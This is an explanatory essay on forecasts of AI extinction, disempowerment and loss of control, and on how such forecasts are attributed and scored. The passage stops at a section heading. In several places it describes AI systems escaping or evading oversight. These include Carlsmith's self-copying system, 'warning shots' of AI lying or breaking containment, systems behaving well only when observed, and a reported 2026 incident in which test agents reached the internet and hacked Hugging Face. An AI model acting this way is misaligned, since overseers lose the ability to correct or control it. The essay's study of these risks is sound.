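# Expert predictions about the long-run outcomes of advanced AI, and how they are checked

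## Kinds of prediction and the two ways of checking them

The worry that machines might escape human control goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and recent progress in AI has revived it. Some experts now think it plausible that AI could cause human extinction. Others think it implausible, either because they believe AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time. A third group objects to giving the risk a probability at all.

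These views reach the public through surveys, forecasting tournaments, interviews and signed letters, often reduced to a single percentage. Checking that percentage means asking whether the person or group really gave it and whether they were right. Both checks require knowing which event the percentage was about.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, disempowerment, loss of control

Extinction is the simplest outcome: no living humans remain. AI systems that used biological weapons against everyone, and succeeded, would cause it.

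Existential catastrophe covers extinction and also any outcome that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilization from which the survivors' descendants never recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts recoverable catastrophes, however large, in a separate class from irreversible collapse. Under that scheme, a war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe.

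Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to steer their own future, and it does not require AI systems to revolt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages and, with them, their power as customers. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits then have less reason to heed their citizens. In the milder version, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while a booming economy mostly serves AI operations. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

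Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an AI system with so many backup copies that people could remove them all only by an extreme measure such as shutting down the internet. People might still run most of their own affairs in that world, so loss of control does not necessarily mean disempowerment.

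Official definitions of loss of control differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* restricts its discussion mainly to the active kind. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that one common definition, which refers to "no clear path to regaining control", also covers extinction if read literally, because no one would be left to regain control. Two forecasters who each give 10% to "loss of control" may therefore have different futures in mind.

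### Outcome, time limit and conditions

People casually call all of this p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists some meanings speakers give the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after the arrival of either artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) or superintelligence (AI far beyond people at nearly all those tasks).

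A commenter on King's essay imagined two people with nearly the same beliefs about the future. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. One reports a p(doom) of 90% because she counts disempowerment as doom, and the other reports 5% because he doesn't. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that p(doom) can also mean either the chance that a bad outcome will happen or the chance that it is already inevitable.

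Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. The estimate is a good example of a forecast broken into steps. It has six, and each one after the first is a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if something else happens first (here, all the earlier steps).

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion (65%).
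2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but which still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. (Carlsmith keeps this as a separate step because someone optimistic about what the AI systems would do with the future could deny it.)

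The first three probabilities multiply to 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.208. Carlsmith's overall figure was about 5%, so the last three must multiply to roughly a quarter. The same estimates imply a risk of 0.05 / 0.65, or nearly 8%, given that such systems become feasible by 2070, and about 24% given all of the first three steps. A journalist could correctly report 5%, 8% or 24%, as long as the article also stated the condition. Carlsmith adds that the overall figure is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps holding, and asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

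### Four kinds of record

Most evidence about what experts think comes from survey answers, tournament forecasts, interview remarks and signed texts.

In a survey, the organizers put the same written question to many people and usually publish the answers without names. The results show how the people who replied answered that wording at that time, but not what any particular researcher thinks. They support a claim about the whole field only if the invited people who didn't reply think much like those who did; otherwise, the result suffers from non-response bias. The wording or format can also shift the answers, which researchers call a framing effect. The choice of whom to ask can make a large difference too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% from an audience at Harvard, on a question adapted from a survey in which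 AI researchers had given a median of 5%. The audience was self-selected, which probably explains a good part of the gap, though the wording, answer format and date also differed.

A forecasting tournament is more demanding. The organizers set the question, the deadline and the rule for resolution (settling a question once its outcome is known), and they record who forecast what. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments) had to explain their probabilities and spent four months trying to persuade each other. Such a record contains reasons as well as numbers, and it lets researchers compare a person's long-run views with their results on short-run questions. But a tournament involves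 a small group who agreed to spend months on it, so it is weak evidence about what AI researchers in general believe.

If an interview was recorded, there is little room for dispute about who said what and when, but the question is usually too vague for the answer to be a precise prediction. Interviewers tend to ask for a p(doom) without specifying the outcome or the deadline, and speakers answer in round numbers. An editor may also cut a condition the speaker attached. An interview remark is therefore decent evidence of whether someone is worried, but not of the exact probability they would give.

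Signing a text shows that a person was willing to endorse its wording publicly, but it doesn't reveal what probability they assign to an outcome unless the text states one. Two people who put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% and 60% could both sincerely sign a call to treat the danger as a priority. A missing signature doesn't establish disagreement either, since the person may have disliked one phrase or never seen the letter.

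### The attribution check

An attribution check means finding out whether a person or group said what others report, in what words, when and about what. An accuracy check means comparing a forecast with what happened. A reported forecast can pass one check and fail the other, since a journalist may correctly quote a forecast that turned out wrong or garble one into a version that comes true by luck.

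Suppose a 2024 article states that Carlsmith puts the risk at 5%. That was Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021, but by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10% and said so in a note on the document's first page. Anyone can check the attribution in a few minutes by opening the document. Checking the prediction's accuracy has to wait until 2070, a year Carlsmith chose partly because many readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified.

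A prediction's attribution can be checked even if the person who made it declined to give numbers. Checking its accuracy is harder, but sometimes possible. For example, a claim that AI will never acquire some ability would be refuted if a system acquired it, though the claim could never be confirmed.

Surveys call for an extra step, because reports of them often go wrong in the arithmetic rather than the quotation. Imagine nine researchers who give these probabilities of catastrophe:

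0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 75%

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 144 / 9 = 16%. The mean is much higher than the median because a few high answers pull it up. If the most worried researcher's answer went from 75% to 99%, the mean would rise to almost 19% and the median would stay at 5%.

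If the median answer for the chance of catastrophe is 5%, that is the probability given by the person in the middle, not the share of researchers who "believe it". That share depends on how high a probability counts as belief. Of the nine, one (11%) thinks catastrophe more likely than not, four (44%) give it at least a one-in-ten chance, and eight give it some chance above zero. A headline could use any of these figures to describe the same nine people. Real answers have a similar shape. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one question in its 2023 survey of AI researchers.

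### The accuracy check

Forecasting researchers commonly grade a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but states *q* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The score is useful only over many questions, because a single result is mostly luck. A forecaster who gives 5% to something that then happens may have been sensible, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen.

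This method works poorly for long-run forecasts about AI, because the deadlines are decades away and there is only one world to observe. If humans go extinct, nobody will be around to compute the scores. Anyone who does grade an extinction forecast will therefore record the outcome as 0, so the lowest forecast will always get the best score. After a century without extinction, a forecast of 5% would score 0.0025 and one of 50% would score 0.25, however great the danger had been. People would survive disempowerment, but they might well disagree about whether it had happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

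Years without a catastrophe provide only weak evidence about whether pessimistic or optimistic forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe per century and another gives 50%, and each thinks the risk is the same every year. The first gives a 0.95 probability of getting through a century, and so 0.95^(1/10) = 0.995 for any ten years. The second gives 0.50^(1/10) = 0.933 for any ten years. Both expect a decade to pass quietly, so ten quiet years would favor the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.995 / 0.933, or about 1.07. Someone who began with even odds between them would end up at about 52 to 48. A quiet century would favor the first by a factor of only 1.9, and reaching ten to one would take about 360 years.

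The assumption of constant risk matters here. Many people who expect catastrophe tie it to the arrival of much more capable systems, so for them a quiet decade before that arrival is not evidence either way. A forecast that puts the whole 50% inside the next ten years is much more testable, because ten quiet years would favor the 5%-per-century forecast over it by a factor of about two.

### Substitutes for waiting

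One way to check long-run forecasts without waiting for the final outcome is to score the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions as resolved, on subjects that include bioweapons, renewable energy and AI progress. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall, so the results give no reason to trust one group's long-run views over the other's. Even if one group had done much better, that would have been only some evidence for its long-run views, because skill at predicting renewable energy may not carry over to predicting extinction.

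Dated milestones bear more directly on the subject. Many forecasters have predicted when AI would reach some level of ability, and those predictions can be checked when the dates arrive. But a milestone tests only one step in an argument and leaves the conclusion uncertain. If the systems in Carlsmith's first step turned out to be feasible well before 2070, the 65% probability he gave that step would become 100%, and his original 5% estimate for the conclusion would rise to nearly 8%. The remaining steps, including the hard ones about whether such systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, would be as uncertain as before.

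The third substitute is warning signs. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak AI system lies to people, breaks out of a contained environment or gets unauthorized access to resources, early enough for people to notice and respond. Warning shots should raise concern, but their absence is harder to interpret, because more capable systems can better predict which misbehavior humans will detect and so may behave well under observation even if no one has fixed the underlying problem.

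At least one incident has since fit the description. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing in an isolated environment had gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. How much this should shift anyone toward the 5% or the 50% forecast depends on how likely each forecaster thought such an incident was. If both had expected one by 2026, it is no better evidence for choosing between them than a decade without incidents would be. A warning sign can test forecasts only if forecasters write down its probability before it appears.

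## The 1970 Life magazine article and other early statements

Predictions from AI's first decades have had time to come true or fail, but some of the best-known may be misattributed. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature in *Life* magazine on November 20, 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Darrach also quoted him as warning that once computers got control, "we might never get it back". Minsky denied the three-to-eight-year prediction when he saw it in print, but writers still cite it as his.

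### What Darrach wrote

The article is about Shakey (Darrach spelled it "Shaky"), a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI International, in California. Darrach describes a scientist typing an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stops at each open door to inspect the room, and finds the block in the fourth one. Its wheels are too small to climb the platform, so it pushes a ramp over, nudges the ramp until the gap closes, drives up and pushes the block off.

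Minsky predicted that in three to eight years there would be a machine able to read Shakespeare, grease cars, tell jokes, get into fights and "play office politics". It would then teach itself, reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Darrach reports putting this timetable to other AI researchers. Many thought it might be somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but all agreed that such a machine would come.

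The remarks about control come later in the article and have no date. Researchers at Project MAC, Minsky's laboratory at MIT, expected computers to design better computers, which would design better ones still, and Darrach quotes Minsky as fearing that this process "could get out of control". According to the article, switching the machines off would not solve the problem, because by then a country might depend on them for its defense or its whole economy, and the Russians were only about three years behind. Darrach imagines a computer in that position ranking its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. The line about never getting control back follows, along with the suggestion that people would survive only if the computers allowed it and, with luck, as pets.

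The passage describes loss of control and disempowerment, an outcome that depends on people first putting computers in charge of essential systems. Darrach adds that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert thought the control problem had to be solved before anyone did so. Quoting only the line about pets leaves out this qualification.

### The evidence against the quotations

Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, collected the objections to the article. The most damaging comes from Bert Raphael, whom Darrach names as one of the heads of the Shakey project. Raphael told the historian Pamela McCorduck that the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. He also complained of "many direct quotes that were imaginary or completely out of context". McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote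 a long rebuttal. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, reports that Minsky vehemently denied the "three to eight years" statement and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

Some of Raphael's account fits other evidence. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) includes recollections from Peter Hart, who worked on the robot. Hart recalls that the team moved to a more powerful computer in 1970 and began rewriting much of the software around the same time. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at nearby Stanford University, remembers Shakey "slowly and laboriously" computing models of its surroundings. He guesses that it probably never covered a kilometer in its working life, a distance it would have covered in under ten minutes at the speed Darrach gives.

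Darrach's account of the demonstration had some basis in fact, though. The same article includes an email from Bill Gates, who saw the project's film and visited the laboratory as a high-school student. He recalled that Shakey "decided to move things around so it could go up a ramp". Hart confirms another detail in Darrach's story, that the robot used dark baseboards to correct its position. Darrach may have taken a real feat from a film or a conversation, made it faster, and described it as if he had been there.

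Darrach claims that with the right equipment Shakey could travel on the moon for months without instructions from Earth, collecting rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices. The real robot worked in half a dozen rooms furnished with large blocks, painted so that its camera could see their edges. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* reports that it could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects, but Crevier judged that it could barely manage a straight corridor.

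Darrach also calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". That mistake and the misspelling of the robot's name show carelessness, but they are only weak evidence against the quotations. Raphael's charge that Darrach described a demonstration he never saw is more serious, because a journalist who would do that might also invent quotations.

Still, the evidence is not conclusive. Raphael worked in California and could not vouch for what Minsky told Darrach. AI researchers also had reasons to disown an embarrassing article. Hart, decades later, was much milder than McCorduck, saying only that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". Darrach reported that other researchers found the timetable wishful, which suggests he had some timetable to show them, unless he invented that too. But Minsky's denial came years before the forecast could fail, so he was not just backing away from a failed prediction. Darrach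 most likely garbled or made up the line. Anyone who presents it as Minsky's view should at least mention the denial.

### Which quotations the denial covers

Crevier's account and the 1997 interview both concern the "three to eight years" quotation. McCorduck's account is broader, since she writes that Minsky denied "quotations" but doesn't say which ones. The rebuttal would show what he denied, but Muehlhauser had not seen it and ended his study by asking whether anyone still had a copy.

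There is direct evidence that Minsky rejected the forecast, but only indirect evidence about the remarks on control and pets. The remarks come from an unreliable article, Minsky may have denied them too, and nobody has confirmed them. A careful writer could say that *Life* attributed them to Minsky in an article whose quotations he disputed.

Minsky's own publications are better evidence of what he believed. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote more boldly that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Both predictions are very optimistic, but a generation is much longer than eight years. They also fit poorly with Minsky's later memory of his views. In the 1997 interview he said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field,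 that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or of McCarthy offering anything like it before 1977.

The best signed source on control is Minsky's (1984) epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. Minsky describes a future in which people tell computers what they want and leave the programming to the machines, and he sees three risks in it.

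- The more freedom people give a servant over how to carry out their wishes, the more they expose themselves to accidents. They may learn that it misread their goals only when it is too late to turn back.
- People deceive themselves about what they want. They imagine that they have clear wishes and merely struggle to express them.
- The "ultimate risk" comes when people build goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful. With such machines, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

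The epilogue's worry is close to the one in *Life*, since both texts involve machines that improve themselves and a loss of control that people may be unable to reverse. But the epilogue doesn't mention pets or Russians, gives no timetable, and places more weight on people's confusion about their own goals. Its examples come from fiction, including Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, the robots in that story follow an order to guard people from harm, and they do so by interfering in every part of people's lives and lobotomizing those who resist.

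The epilogue shows that by 1984 Minsky held the opinion Darrach had reported. He could have formed it after 1970, though, so the epilogue doesn't prove that he expressed it that year, let alone in those words.

Even the signed text exists in more than one version. MIT's copy is dated October 1, 1984, but Muehlhauser, in a post reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, dates the original to 1983 and notes that the online version differs slightly. Another copy, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, has a notice that it was "considerably revised". The passage on the ultimate risk is worded slightly differently in the 1983 text and MIT's copy, so anyone who quotes it should name the version.

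### How the disputed forecast circulates

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that catalogs failed forecasts, lists the "three to eight years" line among its falsified predictions, with 1978 as the deadline. The entry, titled *Marvin Minsky*, gives a *Life* interview as its source and omits the denial. According to the entry, Minsky went wrong by relying on rapid extensions of symbolic AI, the approach that programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules. Darrach's article gives no such reason for the timetable. *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on AIWS.net, calls the robot "Shakey the Dog" and also repeats the line.

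The disputed quotation was unnecessary, because the archive also lists Minsky's 1967 forecast, which is genuine. The archive joins two parts of his sentence without marking the cut, but this doesn't change the meaning. If "within a generation" means thirty years, that forecast failed in 1997, and it is almost as good as the 1970 quotation for showing that Minsky was too optimistic. People probably prefer the 1970 quotation because it is shorter and more extreme.

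### Turing, Wiener and Good in the original

Other early statements about machines taking control are easier to check because the people who made them wrote them down. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought they would soon outstrip human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded. He set no date, gave no probability, and did not say whether people would live well or badly afterward. His conclusion is therefore evidence that he expected loss of control if such machines arrived, but not that he expected extinction.

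Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, was more concerned with how people might lose control of machines. His 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considers a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that people can't step in before it has finished. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His example was the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Minsky used the same fable in 1984. Wiener was warning people about what to do rather than forecasting what would happen, so later events can't prove him right or wrong as they could a dated prediction.

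The British mathematician I. J. Good made forecasts as well as a conditional argument. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

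People often leave out the rest of the sentence, which jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In it, Good adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good seems to promise that people could stop inventing things and let the machine do the rest, but this condition makes the promise depend on solving a problem that he leaves open. The condition is also strange, because people would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it, and that advice is only worth having if the machine is already docile.

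It would be just as misleading to cite the condition as evidence that Good predicted disaster. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." jefftk takes this to mean that Good feared people would destroy themselves without one. On that reading, Good thought in 1965 that building the machine was dangerous, but that failing to build it was more dangerous.

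Good's dates are a separate matter. Muehlhauser found four forecasts over eleven years:

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", which could then design a better one | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (1972 to 1989), if it happened within a century at all |
| 1962 | A machine that could learn how it was built and design a better one | 1978 |
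| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All of these dates have passed without such a machine. Only the 1959 and 1965 forecasts came with even a rough probability. In 1959 Good thought it "odds on" that the artificial brain would arrive within a century, that is, by 2059. The 1965 forecast can already be scored. "More probable than not" means more than 50%, so its Brier score is above 0.25, a little worse than a forecast of 50% would have got. One scored forecast is weak evidence of Good's skill as a forecaster. His estimates together are better evidence, because they were all too early and his middle date moved about fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970.

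### Simon's "within twenty years"

Another often-cited example of early hype comes from Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer at what is now Carnegie Mellon University who later won the Nobel prize in economics. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions dates the sentence to 1965 and counts it as a failure in 1985. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which would move the deadline to 1980.

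Simon wrote the sentence as part of an argument about comparative advantage, though read alone it seems to predict that machines would make human workers unnecessary. Comparative advantage is the principle that people and machines should each do the work at which they are relatively best, even if one side is better at everything. Suppose a machine can do the bookkeeping of twenty clerks or the digging of two laborers. It is better than a person at both, but while machines are scarce, its owner gains most by using it for bookkeeping and hiring people to dig.

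Simon applied this to the jobs of 1980. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. They would be "somewhat less involved" in an organization's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did that work. He was forecasting gradual change in offices and factories, far short of what later surveys call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

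Even in context, Simon's prediction failed, because he wrote that machines would be technically capable of any human work in twenty years, and in 1980 they weren't. But read in context, the sentence doesn't suggest that he expected human labor to become obsolete. Muehlhauser concludes only that it isn't clear that Simon was talking about anything like HLMI.

Simon also predicted, in a 1957 talk, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess forecast was clear and badly wrong, since a computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

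### Muehlhauser's study of early forecasts

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether past failed predictions about AI were a good reason to discount new ones. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, then tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He describes the work as incomplete and unsystematic.

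Muehlhauser's main finding is that the hype was real but people often exaggerate it. The hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, when several leading researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. One reason was that some of them believed a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Muehlhauser's two examples of exaggeration are Simon's sentence, which means less than it seems to, and Darrach's article, which is unreliable.

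After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the earlier failures had embarrassed the field. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge of a narrow subject, such as how to configure a computer order. In a collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual predictions of human-level AI were made between 1971 and 1992. The record looks like one long period of optimism followed by two decades with very few predictions. This weakens a popular argument against current forecasts, that researchers have been predicting human-level AI every few years since the 1950s.

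That collection is a poor sample, as Muehlhauser points out. Of its 65 forecasts, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups made 46 of the forecasts, or about 70%. (The study gives 29 for the remainder, which should be 19 if the other figures are right.) Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to write about it, and most early papers on AI contain no timeline.

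Some skeptics did leave a record. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, considered what people should do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over. He thought this was "a long way in the future" and might never happen. His view has held up better than Good's predicted date of 1978, but it was also a much safer prediction because Shannon gave no date. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky argue for faster progress and remained unconvinced. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

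The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but found its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject at the time, mostly talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have held views closer to Shannon's and Pierce's. He admits that he finds it hard to be sure because he knows how the next fifty years went.

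A survey gives a less selective picture than these quotations. In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a question about when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973 that 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). The middle respondent therefore expected it between 1992 and 2022. The first two groups, more than half the total, were too optimistic, and the third has not been proved wrong.

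The survey didn't ask how confident people were, so a near-certain answer of 1990 counts the same as a guess. It does allow a rough check on Darrach's report two years earlier that "give us 15 years" was a common reply among AI researchers. At most about a quarter of Michie's respondents could have agreed. Both reports could be accurate, since Darrach may have spoken mainly to enthusiasts and Michie's group included people who only worked close to the field. But someone who had read only the *Life* article would have thought computer scientists were much more optimistic than they were.

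## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked thousands of AI researchers when machines will outperform people and how good or bad the result will be. Katja Grace led the surveys, which went out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Michie's 1972 survey had sixty-seven respondents and asked only about dates. Many claims about what "AI researchers" think of extinction come from the AI Impacts surveys, including the familiar figure of 5%.

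AI Impacts does not seem to have published the results of its 2024 survey, so the newest figures date from October 2023. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in July 2025, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the results should be out soon. She still described them as "coming soon" in the *FAQ* on the survey's methods, posted on the AI Impacts blog on October 31, 2025. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists the earlier surveys but not the 2024 one.

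### How the organizers ran the surveys

In the summer of 2022 the organizers wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted only half because they were sharing their list of addresses with another survey team. They got 738 responses, a response rate of 17%.

In October 2023, AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals in 2022. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The survey was probably the largest of AI researchers up to that time.

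The two years' results can probably be compared even though the 2023 survey recruited from more venues, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the whole group.

The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. An invitation about extinction would have attracted people who worry about it and perhaps put off people who find the subject silly. The team also wanted a high response rate, so it ran a trial that offered $50 to one group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered everyone $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. It sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders afterward.

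Each respondent got a random selection of the questions, such as questions about four of 39 tasks that AI might learn to do, or one of three questions about extinction. This kept the survey short and made it possible to test how wording affected the answers. People who got one wording should resemble people who got another, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

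*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it (excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions), and that 90% answered even the most-skipped question. Readers who notice that only about a quarter of respondents answered a particular question sometimes conclude that the rest refused, but most of the rest were never shown it, because questions were assigned at random.

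### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Every respondent was asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers are therefore forecasts conditional on HLMI arriving.

Near the end, each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

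- The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause it.
- The control version asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it.
- The century version repeated the general one but added "within the next 100 years". The organizers introduced it in 2023.

| Question | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Gave 10% or more in 2023 | Respondents in 2023 |
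|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control | Not asked | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, century | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

The 2022 samples were much smaller: 559 people answered the impact question, 149 the general version and 162 the control version.

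*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the shares for the extinction questions in one passage as people who answered "greater than" 10%, but in its abstract and a chart as people who answered 10% or more. The difference matters because many people answered exactly 10%. "10% or more" must be right, because if 51% of people had answered more than 10% to the question about humans failing to control AI, the median answer to that question would have been above 10%, and it wasn't.

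The answers to the four questions don't fit together very well, although their medians are close and the organizers call them mostly consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the control version should get a probability no higher than the general version's. It got a higher one, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. The medians had the same gap in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. People often find a specific story more believable than the broader event that includes it, and the control version supplies such a story. It would be a mistake to read the 10% as researchers' considered estimate of the danger from loss of control.

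The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome on the impact question was only 9%, against 14% to 19% for the extinction questions, although nearly all of the same people answered both. This is puzzling because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction, and respondents to the impact question were told to assume that HLMI arrives, which should if anything raise the probability. When answering the extinction questions, some of them may have been thinking of disasters from AI weaker than HLMI, or of a disempowerment they wouldn't call extremely bad. The format probably matters too, because respondents had to divide the probability among five outcomes on the impact question but considered a single bad outcome on the extinction questions.

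The century version has a slightly lower mean than the general one, as consistency requires, and the small gap suggests that respondents who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it within a hundred years.

The median probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" outcomes has stayed at 5% since 2016, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Both fell during fourteen months in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed open letters about AI risk, and respondents came to expect HLMI much sooner.

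### Optimists who allow for disaster

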